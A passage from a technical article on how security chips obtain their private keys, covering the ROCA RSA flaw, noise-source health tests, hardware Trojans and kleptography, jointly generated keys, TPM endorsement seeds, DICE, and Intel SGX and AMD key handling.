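where M is the product of the first several dozen primes, 2 × 3 × 5 and so on, and k and a are random whole numbers. A number of this form can't be divisible by any of the primes in M. The chip therefore wastes less time on candidates with small factors, and probably for this reason Infineon chose the form.

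This structure makes the primes much less random. In a 512-bit RSA key, each prime has 256 bits, but M has 219 bits. That leaves about 37 bits for k, and a adds about 62, so the chip picks each prime from about 2^99 possibilities. That is too many to try one by one, but the researchers found that they could replace M with a smaller divisor of M. This left far fewer values of a to guess, and each guess still fixed enough of the prime for Coppersmith's method to calculate the rest.

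The researchers estimated how long one key would take to break on a single core of a university computer cluster, and what it would cost on rented Amazon computers in 2017:

| RSA key length | Longest time on one cluster core | Highest cost on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |

On average, the attack takes half as long and costs half as much. An attacker can divide the work among many computers. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would have cost about $20,000 on average, which is too expensive for attacking a whole product line but affordable for impersonating one valuable machine. The attack could not feasibly break the 4,096-bit keys.

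Unlike the Taiwanese fault, the flaw affected every RSA key that the library generated, though not every length was practical to break. The flawed method had been in use since 2012 at the latest, and Nemec and colleagues estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. They found the flawed form in 55% of keys from a sample of about 130,000 Estonian citizens' identity cards and in keys from 10 of 41 laptops with TPMs. The form is easy to recognize from the public key, so attackers could pick out weak keys in microseconds.

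Devices containing the library had passed FIPS 140-2 certification and Common Criteria certification at EAL5+, a higher level than the Taiwanese chip's. Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code. Nemec and colleagues argue that this secrecy delayed discovery of the flaw, and they criticize the certification process for giving credit to designs that are hard for attackers to obtain.

CRoCS, the researchers' group, reported in *Public disclosure* that Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and others had released updates and guidance. Many smart cards keep their software in read-only memory, so nobody could repair the library on those cards. One remedy was to generate a key outside the card and import it, which is a form of injection.

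Elliptic-curve keys avoid this problem because the chip doesn't have to construct primes. The key still depends on the noise source and on the software that reads it.

### Health tests and what they miss

A modern TRNG tests its own output while it runs. In January 2018, after all three studies, NIST published its current requirements for noise sources, which include tests at start-up and during operation. The start-up tests must cover at least 1,024 consecutive samples, and the chip can't use those samples until they pass.

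NIST offers two standard tests, which its presentation describes as needing few resources. The repetition count test checks for a source stuck on one value, and the adaptive proportion test checks for a value that has become much too common. The designer sets the limits based on the claimed min-entropy and an acceptable rate of false alarms.

The repetition count test fails after 21 identical bits in a row when the source has a claimed min-entropy of one bit per one-bit sample and the false-alarm probability is set to about one in a million. With the same settings, the adaptive proportion test fails if the value of the first bit appears at least 589 times in a 1,024-bit window.

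The Taiwanese patterns show why both tests are useful. A generator stuck at zero quickly fails the repetition count test. The pattern 001001001 never has more than two identical bits in a row, so it passes that test. But a window that begins with 0 contains 683 zeros, well over the limit, so the pattern fails the adaptive proportion test.

An older, weaker test required by FIPS 140-2 would have missed the 001 pattern. It compared each block of output with the one before, and on this chip a block could be as short as 16 bits. Because 16 is not a multiple of 3, consecutive 16-bit blocks of the pattern always differ.

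The newer tests also miss some failures. A generator that produces 0101 forever has no randomness, yet it passes both because no two consecutive bits match and each value appears exactly 512 times in a window. According to its *Theory of Operation*, the OpenTitan TRNG adds a bucket test and a Markov test. The Markov test can detect this alternation because it checks how each bit depends on the one before.

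No statistical test can establish that numbers are unpredictable. A simulation that combines the output of several perfectly regular oscillators can pass most such tests, although anyone who knows the starting state can calculate every bit. A generator sabotaged so that its output depends on a secret number can also pass most of them, although anyone who knows that number can calculate the output. Evaluators therefore also examine how the circuit is supposed to produce randomness.

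NIST requires the designer to explain the noise source and estimate its min-entropy. A laboratory then analyzes a million consecutive samples and another 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 restarts. The restarts matter for device keys because a source that is unpredictable after running for an hour might still produce nearly the same initial output each time it powers up. NIST credits the source with no more min-entropy than the lowest of the estimates, including the designer's.

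BSI's requirements, AIS 20/31, put more weight on explaining the source's random behavior. For a physical noise source, the designer has to provide a stochastic model, a mathematical description of the circuit's random behavior that evaluators can check against measurements. The chip also has to detect total failure of the source and test the quality of the source's output during operation. Companies often have to work with both sets of rules, which NIST's *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (2026) compares.

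NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) specifies how to connect a noise source to the algorithm that produces the final random numbers. One permitted construction starts the algorithm with a value from a generator outside the device. This can help a chip that has no good noise source of its own, but whoever operates the outside generator might keep the value and recompute the chip's keys.

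The checks would have had different effects on the three failures:

| Failure | Health tests on the noise source | Comparison of public keys |
|---|---|---|
| Network devices that generated keys too early | No help unless the software waits for enough randomness | Finds identical keys and shared primes |
| Stuck generators in Taiwanese cards | Should have stopped key generation, but some cards skipped them | Found 103 of the 184 broken keys |
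| ROCA | No help, because the noise source was sound | No help, because the primes rarely repeat |

An issuer can compare public keys with little extra effort, since it already receives all of them. Bernstein and colleagues recommend the comparison, but only to detect certain failures. For elliptic-curve keys, the issuer can look only for exact duplicates, because these keys have no primes to share.

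### Whether an HSM generates safer keys

Richardson cites better-assured randomness as an advantage of generating keys outside the device, which is reasonable. A factory can test an HSM at length, and it can afford expensive noise sources because it needs only a few machines. It can also combine several independent sources and keep the machines at a steady temperature. Each chip, by contrast, has its own small TRNG, which the tester can examine only briefly, and manufacturing variations can make some copies worse than others.

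However, a certificate alone is weak evidence that the HSM is better. Factories commonly choose HSMs with FIPS or Common Criteria certificates, but devices in both the Taiwanese and ROCA cases had certificates under the same schemes. Showing that the HSM is better therefore requires testing and inspection beyond certification.

A fault in an HSM's generator can also weaken many more keys than a fault in one chip's TRNG. If the TRNG sticks in 1% of a million chips, about 10,000 chips have weak keys. If the manufacturer instead injects keys from a single HSM and its generator is faulty, all million keys may be weak. On average, the HSM leads to fewer weak keys if the chance of such a fault is below 1%, which seems likely for a well-tested machine. But a manufacturer might prefer a near-certain small loss to a small chance of losing every key, particularly if it can find and discard many of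 the weak chips.

This comparison assumes that chips fail independently, but ROCA shows that they may not. Every chip with the flawed library generated RSA keys in the same flawed way, across many manufacturers' products. A faulty HSM affects only the factories that use it, unless the fault is in a design or library that other HSMs share. The factory can also replace the HSM before making more chips, but it can't replace a library in a chip's read-only memory. In either case, the keys in products that customers already have stay weak until somebody replaces them.

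None of the three studies traced weak keys to a factory's HSM. This is only mildly reassuring, because the studies covered only keys that were public or collected for the research, and an HSM's owner may have reasons not to report a fault. There is also little evidence that injection has helped. It includes the two Infineon TPM keys mentioned earlier, which had apparently come from outside the chip and avoided the ROCA flaw.

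#### A good key in a chip with a bad generator

Injection doesn't remove the need for a good generator in the chip. An elliptic-curve signature normally uses a fresh secret random number k. If a chip signs two different messages, reduced to the numbers e₁ and e₂, with the same k, the signatures have the same r and two different values, s₁ and s₂. Anyone who has both signatures can calculate

k = (e₁ − e₂)/(s₁ − s₂) and then d = (s₁k − e₁)/r,

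with all arithmetic modulo n. This reveals the device key d no matter how well an HSM generated it. An attacker who can guess k needs only one signature.

Heninger and colleagues found that this failure was more widespread than shared primes. They computed private keys for 105,728 SSH servers that used DSA, an older signature scheme with the same weakness. In most cases, two devices that had generated the same private key also used the same k. They collected at most a few signatures from each server, so they probably missed many vulnerable servers.

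A chip can avoid the problem by calculating k from the private key and the message with a hash function, so that different messages get different, unpredictable values. Heninger and colleagues knew of no such weakness in RSA signatures. A manufacturer that injects elliptic-curve keys because it distrusts the chip's TRNG therefore also has to check how the chip signs.

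## Deliberately weakened generators and keys made jointly by chip and factory

A designer or foundry can know a chip's private key, even if the key never leaves the chip, by changing how the chip generates it. Bellemare distinguishes between a manufacturer that may try to read a chip's secrets but builds the chip as designed, and one that alters the design. On-chip generation protects the key only if the manufacturer follows the design.

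For example, a saboteur could make each chip compute its device key from its serial number and the same secret built into every chip. The keys would all differ, but anyone with the secret could recompute them.

### A generator with only 32 random bits

A foundry may not need to add any circuits to weaken a generator. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues sabotaged a generator by changing only its dopants, the impurities that give regions of silicon their electrical properties. Such a change can fix a circuit's output at one value without altering the wires or transistor outlines, so photographs of the chip still match its layout.

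Their example was the generator design in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which passes random bits through a cipher before releasing them. In the sabotaged version, only 32 bits of the cipher's input were random, and the saboteur had chosen the rest. The output still passed NIST's statistical tests, because a cipher's output looks random even if most of its input is fixed. The chip also passed its built-in self-test. Health tests on the noise source would not detect the sabotage, because it affects a later stage.

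If a chip made its device key with this generator, a saboteur who knew the fixed bits could try all 2^32 possibilities in about a day on one processor core. The search would be much harder for outsiders who didn't know those bits.

In 2013 Becker and colleagues knew of no hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a chip) outside academic research. They thought the main practical obstacle was probably reverse-engineering the design and learning how the manufacturer tests it. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) lists security flaws in commercial and military chips that investigators eventually attributed to honest mistakes. This is only weak evidence that sabotage is rare, because a successful Trojan would not appear on such a list.

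### Public keys that carry the private key

If a saboteur hides a secret in the chip, anyone who takes the chip apart and finds the secret can compute the keys too. Young and Yung described attacks that avoid this problem in *The Dark Side of "Black-Box" Cryptography* (1996) and developed them further in *Kleptography* (1997). The 1996 paper's subtitle, "Should We Trust Capstone?", refers to a US government chip related to Clipper.

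In a kleptographic attack, the chip contains the saboteur's public key. When the chip generates its own key pair, it encrypts information about the private key so that only the saboteur can read it, and hides the result in the public key it exports. With RSA, the chip can do this by choosing its primes so that part of the modulus matches the encrypted information. The saboteur then needs only the chip's certificate to recover the private key. A reverse engineer would find the saboteur's public key, but Infosecurity Magazine's *The Dark Side of Cryptography* explains that this key is not enough to exploit the flaw.

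Everyone else sees an ordinary public key. The factory has received no private key, and the issuer has correctly certified a key that belongs to a real chip. Someone else may therefore know the private key even if the chip exports only the public key.

### Adding a secret from outside

The chip can instead generate its key jointly with an outside party, such as the factory's provisioning appliance or the buyer. For an elliptic-curve key, the simplest version has four steps:

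1. The chip picks a secret number x and sends out the point X = xG.
2. The outside party picks a random secret number y and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip computes its private key, d = x + y, modulo n.
4. The outside party computes the public key, Q = X + yG, and the issuer certifies it.

The two results match because

X + yG = xG + yG = (x + y)G = dG.

Anyone who has X and y can check Q without knowing x. If the chip ignored y and used another private key, its signatures would not match the certificate. Like any public key the chip exports, X still needs an authentication tag.

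The outside party has X, y and Q, but to calculate d it also needs x. Getting x from X is as hard as getting any other private key from its public key. A saboteur who can predict x still needs y, and subtracting X from Q gives yG, which doesn't reveal y.

| What someone has | Can they find d? |
|---|---|
| x but not y | No, if y was random |
| y but not x | No, if the chip picked x from enough possibilities |
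| y and X, where x has only 2^32 possible values | Yes, by trying each x until xG equals X |
| x and y | Yes, by adding them |

The outside party can delete y once the chip has its certificate. If it keeps y and a thief steals the value, the key is still safe as long as the chip's generator works. If the generator is weak, the result is similar to injection, because the outside party could work out the key but people without y could not.

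### Why the chip has to commit first

Sending X commits the chip to x before it learns y. Suppose instead that the chip received y first, n is 101, and a saboteur wants the private key to be 5. If y is 88, the chip could choose x = 18, because 18 + 88 = 106, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 101. It would then send X = 18G, and the check on Q would succeed even though the saboteur knew the key in advance.

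If the chip has to send X first, it can't adjust x to suit y. Whatever x it chose, a random y makes every value of d equally likely. *Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and colleagues, 2013) proves that this holds for a similar protocol even if the device is malicious. The paper also explains that sending a device random numbers to mix into its key isn't enough, because if the key turned out to be weak, nobody could tell whether the numbers were bad or the device had ignored them.

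In the four-step version, the outside party sees X before it chooses y. It can't make the chip generate a private key it knows, because that would require knowing x, but it could try many values of y until Q had a pattern it wanted. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues prevent this by having the device first send a commitment that hides X and later prove that it used the same x. This takes five point multiplications and a signature check, compared with one multiplication for ordinary key generation. On a $70 home router, generating a 224-bit elliptic-curve key took 0.98 seconds with the protocol and 0.35 seconds without it. Contacting the outside party over the internet brought the total to 1.54 seconds.

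*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that needs less computation. The outside party commits first by sending a hash computed from y and another random number. The chip replies with X, the outside party reveals both numbers, and the chip checks them against the hash. This prevents either side from adapting its choice to the other's. The chip still needs only one point multiplication, which took 17.4 milliseconds on the test device. In the paper's measurements, the additional hash and addition take less than 0.1 milliseconds, so a factory would mainly have to allow time for the extra messages.

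A sabotaged chip could still fake a fault after reading y, restarting each time until d had a pattern the saboteur wanted. About 1,000 attempts would let it fix roughly 10 of the key's 256 bits. That does little harm by itself, but the factory should limit retries and investigate chips that need many.

### Keeping y away from the saboteur

Joint generation doesn't help if the saboteur learns both numbers. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues point out that if a device has no randomness of its own, an eavesdropper who records every message can repeat its calculations and get the key. Their protocol therefore assumes that nobody observes the device's first session with the outside party. Alternatively, the device can combine numbers from several outside parties, so an eavesdropper has to watch all the sessions.

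The assumption that no one observes the session is hard to satisfy in a factory, where the tester relays every message. If y travels unencrypted, the test house can read it. The chip could generate a temporary key to encrypt y, as in OpenTitan's injection process, but a saboteur who can predict the chip's random numbers can predict that key too.

The appliance could instead encrypt y with a key derived from the secret K that OpenTitan's chip and appliance already share. But a foundry that runs the wafer test may have a copy of K. If the foundry had also sabotaged the generator, it would need only a recording of the encrypted y from the final test. The protection would again depend on the foundry and the test house not colluding.

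If the chip vendor sabotages its own design and runs the appliance, it knows both numbers without anyone's help. A buyer who wants protection from the vendor should therefore supply y, preferably after the chips arrive. This could fit the Caliptra arrangement in which the customer signs the certificates, but the vendor would have to build joint generation into the chip's software.

The simple check on Q also requires the chip to use d directly. An OpenTitan chip instead derives its identity key from a root secret and a firmware hash. If it mixed y into the root secret, the outside party could not check the result with Q = X + yG.

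### Joint generation of RSA keys

RSA is harder because the sum of two random numbers is rarely prime. In the RSA protocol of Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, the device commits to two random numbers and receives two more from the outside party. It adds them in pairs, then searches upward from each sum for a suitable prime. The protocol limits the search distance, for example to 2^16, because otherwise the device could choose a distance that canceled out the outside party's number. Finally, the device proves, without revealing the primes, that the modulus is their product. On the router, generating a 2,048-bit key took 104 seconds, including network delays, compared with 51 seconds normally.

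This protocol makes the key random, but a malicious device could still produce a malformed one, such as by using a composite number instead of a prime. Ari Juels and Jorge Guajardo published a stricter protocol in 2002, which requires more proofs and also protects against malformed keys and kleptography. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues count 354 computationally intensive operations for the device in that protocol and 12 in their own. They estimate that the stricter protocol would take more than 40 minutes on their router.

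That might be acceptable for one valuable server, but not for a chip on a tester. Blazy, Towa and Vergnaud later returned to the problem in *Public-Key Generation with Verifiable Randomness*, with a new security model and more general tools for such proofs. Elliptic-curve keys don't need a proof that the key is well formed.

### Leaks through later signatures

A chip with a properly random private key d can still reveal it when signing, because anyone who knows the random number k used to make an elliptic-curve signature can calculate d.

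Suppose a chip and factory generate d jointly, but the chip later picks k with a sabotaged generator that has only 2^32 possible outputs. The saboteur can take a single attestation report and try each possible k until kG matches the signature. That k reveals d, so joint generation gives the buyer almost no protection.

Calculating k from the private key and the message is a good defense against sabotage confined to the generator. But no one can check that the chip does this without knowing the private key, so malicious firmware or more extensive changes to the circuit could still make the chip use a k that the saboteur knows.

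#### Checking the chip's choice of k

True2F provides such a check for login tokens, the small USB devices that sign challenges from websites. The user's browser acts as the outside party. During setup, the token and browser jointly generate a master key. The token then derives a separate key for each website, using a formula that lets the browser verify each public key without learning any private key.

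For every signature, the token and browser also generate k jointly, so the browser knows the point kG but not k. When the browser verifies the signature, the ordinary calculation recovers the point the token used, and the browser compares it with kG. If (r, s) is a valid signature, so is (r, −s), and the token could leak one bit per signature by choosing between them. The browser therefore picks one at random. Websites get normal signatures and don't have to change anything.

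Dauterman and colleagues wrote firmware for a token model that Google employees used, with a 24 MHz processor. The times were:

| Operation | Ordinary token | True2F |
|---|---|---|
| Registering with a website, on the token | 64 ms | 109 ms |
| Logging in, on the token | 23 ms | 57 ms |
| Logging in, including browser delays | 147 ms | 171 ms |

To steal keys through the login messages, a saboteur would have to compromise both the token and the user's computer. But the token could still leak information by varying its response time or using a hidden radio. It could also refuse some requests, which would leak about 10 bits over 1,000 logins, so the authors recommend discarding a token that ever fails. If someone steals a sabotaged token, a secret command could make it reveal everything.

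The same methods could in principle protect attestation. The server that contains the chip would take the browser's place and check each signature before it left the machine. The server wouldn't learn d, so this role wouldn't let it forge reports. But the check would work only if the server were honest, and an attacker who could reach the chip directly could bypass it.

The check is still worthwhile because it makes sabotage harder. Changing a few dopants may be enough to weaken a generator, but a hidden radio or secret command probably needs extra circuits or software, which inspectors are more likely to find. Dauterman and colleagues left post-quantum signatures to future work, so their method doesn't cover the ML-DSA signatures that Caliptra also uses.

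### Spreading a key over chips from several makers

With joint generation, one chip still ends up with the whole private key. Myst, the design in *A Touch of Evil*, divides the key among chips from different manufacturers so that no chip has all of it. Each chip i generates a share xᵢ and computes the point Yᵢ = xᵢG. The public key is the sum of these points, and the matching private key is the sum of the shares, which nobody calculates.

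Here too, the chips have to commit first by exchanging hashes of their points before revealing the points. Otherwise, the last of three chips could wait for Y₁ and Y₂, then send zG − Y₁ − Y₂ for a number z that the saboteur knows. The three points would add up to zG, so the saboteur would know the whole private key, z.

To sign a message, each chip computes a partial signature, and a host computer adds the partial signatures. A saboteur needs the share from every chip in the group to get the private key. If three manufacturers each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three were compromised would be one in a million. The chances may not be independent, though, if the chips share a flawed library like the one that caused the ROCA vulnerability.

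Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three. Generating a key with three chips took 303 milliseconds longer than with one. Signing took about 517 milliseconds for groups of any size up to ten, plus an average of 169 milliseconds for a step the chips can do in advance. All 40 groups together produced 77 signatures per second.

Myst suits an issuer's signing key better than a device key, because few device budgets allow for several security chips. At the measured speed, the board could sign a million certificates in about 3.6 hours, not counting the preparation. However, Myst produces Schnorr signatures, a different kind from the elliptic-curve signatures described earlier, so verifiers would need to support them. If one chip in a group stops responding, the group can't sign, and the operator needs other groups holding shares of the same key. The design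 also depends on the operator loading honest software onto all the chips.

The board, the router software and the True2F firmware are prototypes. A chip manufacturer adopting joint generation would still have to fit it into the factory's secure messaging and decide who supplies y.

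## Secret seeds from which a chip derives its keys

A chip can store a seed instead of a private key and calculate the key whenever it needs it. Both of OpenTitan's provisioning processes work this way, one with seeds from the appliance and the other with seeds from the chip's own generator. A seed takes up little memory and can produce many keys, but anyone with a copy of the seed can produce the same keys.

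### From one seed to many keys

The calculation is called a key derivation function (KDF). It combines the seed S with a public description t of the key the chip needs, and returns a number that looks random:

x = KDF(S, t).

For an elliptic-curve key, the chip can reduce x to a whole number between 1 and n − 1 and use the result as d. For an RSA key, it can expand x into a long stream of numbers with a pseudorandom generator and search that stream for two primes. Neither method adds new randomness, so the same S and t always give the same key.

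The function works in only one direction, so a thief who obtains one derived key can't use it to calculate S or the chip's other keys. But anyone who obtains S can calculate every key whose description they know, including keys the chip hasn't used yet.

Injecting a seed can expose more than injecting a finished signing key. A factory that keeps a copy of the seed may also be able to calculate keys that decrypt the chip's data, as with OpenTitan's injected root secrets. A designer can limit the damage by giving the chip a separate seed for each purpose.

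A seed can come from the chip's TRNG, outside equipment, or a physically unclonable function, which is a circuit that reproduces a value from tiny manufacturing differences so the chip doesn't have to store it.

### The endorsement primary seed in a TPM

The older TPM 1.2 had a single endorsement key, which was always a 2,048-bit RSA key. TPM 2.0 supports many more algorithms, and the manufacturer can't know which one a buyer will want. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry standard for these components, explains that storing a key pair for every likely choice would take a prohibitive amount of memory. Each TPM 2.0 therefore has an endorsement primary seed, from which it can derive any of them:

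1. The manufacturer has the TPM create the seed, or injects one.
2. The manufacturer sends the TPM a template, a public record of the key's algorithm, size and permitted uses. The TPM derives the matching key pair and exports the public key. The manufacturer can repeat this with other templates.
3. The issuer signs a certificate for each public key. The TPM can then leave the factory with only the seed.
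4. The owner's computer later sends one of the same templates, and the TPM derives the same key pair, which matches the certificate.

A template that the manufacturer didn't use also produces a valid key, but that key has no certificate. The command that derives the key can take secret data from the caller as an extra input. For a certified endorsement key, this input must be empty, because otherwise the owner would need the same secret data to derive the same key.

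The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024), a draft standard for endorsement certificates, allows either the TPM to generate the seed or the TPM's manufacturer to generate it and inject it in the manufacturing environment. A flag in the TPM records which method was used. The 2019 library describes primary seeds as "never stored off the TPM in any form". For an injected seed, this can be true only if the manufacturer never saves it, and even then the seed exists briefly outside the chip.

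#### Why a manufacturer would inject the seed

The library notes that a manufacturer may find injection more attractive because a TPM takes an unpredictable time to generate an RSA key. Writing a seed takes a fixed time, and an outside computer can calculate the RSA keys from that seed. The computer must use exactly the same algorithm as the TPM, or the keys will differ.

The manufacturer can also discard seeds that lead to a slow search for primes, which saves the owner time when the TPM derives the key again. This reduces security only slightly, since rejecting the slower half of all seeds would remove one bit of randomness. The seed must have at least twice as many bits as the security strength of the strongest algorithm in the TPM. If that algorithm is RSA-2048, which has a strength of 112 bits, the seed needs at least 224 bits, and if it is AES-256, the seed needs at least 512.

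Another option is to inject the two primes along with the seed, so the TPM doesn't have to search for them. The TPM must then use those primes with only one template, and erase them if the seed changes.

#### What a copy of the seed is good for

On a personal computer, the endorsement key normally only decrypts, because its signatures would let websites and others track the owner. The TPM signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key. To certify that key, an authority encrypts a secret with the TPM's public endorsement key. A genuine TPM releases the secret only if the attestation key is in the same TPM. A thief with the endorsement seed can decrypt the secret on an ordinary computer and so get a certificate for an attestation key that no TPM contains.

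A manufacturer that kept a TPM's endorsement seed could impersonate the TPM, but it couldn't use that seed to calculate the key protecting the owner's disk. The TPM derives its main storage key from a separate storage seed, which it creates itself and replaces when the owner clears the TPM. Most other keys come directly from the random number generator.

An owner can sometimes replace a seed that the manufacturer has seen. TPM 2.0 has a command that changes the endorsement seed to a new random value, though not every type of device has to support it and the computer's maker can block it. Changing the seed makes the old certificates useless. A large company could certify the new keys itself before putting its computers into service, but an individual who relies on the manufacturer's certificate could no longer prove that the TPM is genuine.

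### A seed shared by two companies

In Richardson's "carrot" method, a chip supplier and a device maker both hold each chip's seed. The supplier puts a different secret seed, typically of at least 256 bits, into each chip and sends the device maker a list of the seeds, often by courier. When the finished device first starts, it uses the seed to generate its key pair. Elsewhere, the device maker runs the same calculation, has its issuer certify the public key, and destroys its copy of the private key. The device can receive its certificate in the factory, or other parties can look it up later by serial number.

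The two companies never have to exchange a public key, because each can calculate it. A dishonest test house therefore can't replace the chip's public key on its way to the issuer. The list of seeds still needs protection from changes as well as theft, because someone who added their own seed would get a certificate for a device that didn't exist.

The chip also doesn't need a random number generator, and the device maker can calculate the certificates before assembly, or only when a customer asks for one. Richardson notes that this work can take place offline and even in another country, so the assembly plant can operate with less security. The chip supplier has to run a more secure factory and charges more for its chips. It also has to keep a separate stock for each device maker, since each has the seeds for particular chips.

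| Party | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Chip supplier | The seed, and therefore the private key if it knows how the device derives it |
| Test house that writes the seed into the chip | The seed, if it arrives unencrypted |
| Courier | Nothing, if the list is properly encrypted |
| Device maker's key facility | The seed and private key until it deletes them |
| Assembly plant | Only the public key and certificate |
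| Issuer | Only the public key, if it is separate from the key facility |

Richardson calls the delivery of the seeds the weakest link. The device maker can destroy its copies once it has the certificates, which prevents later theft from the device maker but not from the supplier. A buyer would therefore need assurances from both companies. Injection by a single well-run company would leave fewer copies to protect, so seed-derived keys make most sense when the device maker distrusts its assembly plant more than its chip supplier.

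### The unique device secret in DICE

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), another Trusted Computing Group standard, ties a chip's keys to the software it runs. Each chip has a seed called the unique device secret (UDS). OpenTitan's identity keys, which depend on a hash of the firmware, follow this approach, as do Caliptra's.

At every start, a small fixed part of the chip hashes the first piece of updatable firmware and combines the hash with the UDS. One way to do this is

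C = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware)),

where H is a hash function and HMAC is a keyed checksum built from one. The chip gives C to the firmware and blocks access to the UDS until the next restart. The firmware derives its keys from C, then combines C with a hash of the next program to make a new secret for that program. If an attacker changes the firmware, the chip calculates a different C, and the altered firmware can't derive the old keys.

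The firmware hash adds no protection against someone who has the UDS. Firmware is usually available to anyone who downloads an update or reads a device's flash memory, so a factory with a copy of the UDS can calculate C for every version, including versions released years later.

The calculation works the same way whether the UDS came from the chip's TRNG or from a factory, so a chip's support for DICE doesn't show who could see its keys.

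TPM makers are adopting a similar idea. The Trusted Computing Group's 2024 draft adds endorsement keys that change whenever the TPM's firmware changes. If a flaw in the old firmware might have exposed its keys, the repaired TPM gets a new key that the old firmware can't calculate. However, the TPM also needs a new certificate after every firmware update, even one without important fixes.

### Intel SGX and its two fuse secrets

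Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced with its sixth-generation Core processors, let a program run in an enclave, a protected area that the computer's other software can't read. Every SGX processor has two 128-bit secrets in its fuses. Intel treats the two very differently, according to *Trust is in the Keys of the Beholder* (Jackson, 2017), a master's thesis that reconstructed the system from Intel's publications.

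| | Root Provisioning Key | Root Seal Key |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | An HSM in the Intel Key Generation Facility, which is offline | The manufacturing process |
| Copy at Intel | Yes, in a database | Intel says it keeps none |
| Main purpose | Proving to Intel that the processor is genuine | Encrypting data that enclaves store on disk |

#### Why Intel kept the provisioning key

An SGX processor gets its attestation key over the internet after it leaves the factory, once it has proved to Intel's server that it is a genuine processor with up-to-date firmware. The proof uses a symmetric key, so Intel has to be able to calculate the same key as the processor.

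The processor makes this key by applying a one-way function F to the Root Provisioning Key a number of times that depends on the firmware's security version. In a simplified example where the highest version is 10, version 3 applies F seven times and version 4 applies it six times. A processor with version 4 can apply F once more to get the version 3 key, but nobody can reverse F to get the version 4 key from the version 3 key. If attackers extract the version 3 key through a firmware flaw, Intel can release version 4 and require its key, which can only be calculated from the Root Provisioning Key or a newer key.

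Intel can calculate the keys for all these versions because it has the Root Provisioning Key. It sends only derived keys to its online servers, so an intruder there wouldn't find the original secrets. During enrollment, the processor sends its identity and claimed version in encrypted form. The server sends a challenge, and the processor answers using its derived key. If the answer is right, the processor generates a random private attestation key, and Intel signs a disguised form of it without seeing the key.

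Jackson points out that an earlier study mistakenly concluded that Intel generated and stored these attestation keys. Intel can't recompute them from the Root Provisioning Key, because they contain fresh randomness from the processor. But Intel, or anyone who stole its database, could answer the server's challenge in a processor's place and enroll an ordinary computer as a genuine SGX machine.

Intel could in principle have avoided keeping these secrets by having each processor generate its own root secret, derive a key pair for every future firmware version, and export all the public keys before it left the factory. A shared secret was simpler, because the alternative would have taken more time on the tester and more storage at Intel, and Intel would have had to fix the number of versions in advance.

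#### The key Intel says it deletes

Intel has no comparable need for the Root Seal Key, because only the processor has to decrypt an enclave's stored data. The encryption keys also depend on the enclave's identity and on a 128-bit value that the computer's owner can change. But a copy of the Root Seal Key would remove the main protection, since the other inputs aren't necessarily secret from someone who has the computer.

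In a support article last reviewed in July 2024, Intel writes that the keys are random and that, after burning each one into the fuses, it "removes all traces of the key from its systems". If Intel's systems held each key, even briefly, this would be injection followed by deletion, not on-chip generation. Apple, by contrast, says that its UID is generated inside the chip. Intel doesn't say which machine generates the Root Seal Key, and outsiders can't check the deletion.

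SGX is therefore a clear example of one company keeping one secret and giving up another, but a less certain one of on-chip generation. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Intel no longer publishes documentation on the Root Provisioning Key, so the account of how Intel stores it relies on older documents.

In August 2024, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted both secrets from a processor's fuses. Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to systems without its latest protections. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* explains that the extracted values were still encrypted with another key in the processor's circuitry, which the researcher didn't have. Even a full extraction would have exposed only one processor's secrets, whereas a theft from Intel's database could expose those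 of millions of processors.

Intel's *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023) also announced plans for a business at Intel's key facility that would help other companies adopt DICE and related standards. Intel would become one more company that had seen a customer's device secrets if the service generated them, but not if it only issued certificates.

### AMD's chip secrets

AMD's server processors have a comparable system, SEV-SNP, for attesting virtual machines. AMD states that the processor derives its attestation key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, from secrets unique to the chip and from the version numbers of its firmware. New firmware therefore gives the processor a new attestation key, and AMD's online service supplies a certificate for it.

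The service can supply certificates for firmware released after the chip was sold, without first getting the new public key from the chip. AMD almost certainly has to keep the chip's secrets or values derived from them to do this, since the factory could hardly have collected a public key for every future combination of versions. If so, AMD can also calculate the private keys that sign the reports. This is an inference from how the service works, but it suggests that AMD is in a stronger position than Intel was under the older SGX scheme, in which the processor added its own randomness to the attestation key.

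### Replacing an algorithm after manufacture

Chips in cars and industrial equipment can stay in use for decades, and their signature algorithm may not remain safe that long. The Trusted Computing Group warns that sufficiently powerful quantum computers threaten to break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In a December 2026 joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which is another reason to plan for replacement algorithms. They did not name the affected algorithms.

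A chip with a seed can derive a key for a new algorithm by changing the description t. wolfSSL, a maker of cryptographic software, documents how its TPM software does this for ML-DSA. The software runs the KDF on the TPM's existing seed with the label "MLDSA" to get a 32-byte value, then generates the ML-DSA key pair from that value by a fixed calculation. RSA and elliptic-curve keys can come from the same seed.

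The TPM standard now covers this change. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest. The group says it has added ML-DSA and also ML-KEM, a post-quantum encryption method that a TPM can use for its endorsement key. Older TPMs need a firmware update and enough memory to gain these functions. Their seed may also be too short, because it must have twice as many bits as the security strength of the strongest algorithm.

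The Trusted Computing Group's 2019 library requires an updated TPM to keep deriving the endorsement keys for which the manufacturer issued certificates, even if the update changes how the TPM derives other keys. Otherwise a routine update could leave a computer with a certificate for a key it no longer had.

#### Why a finished key is not a substitute for a seed

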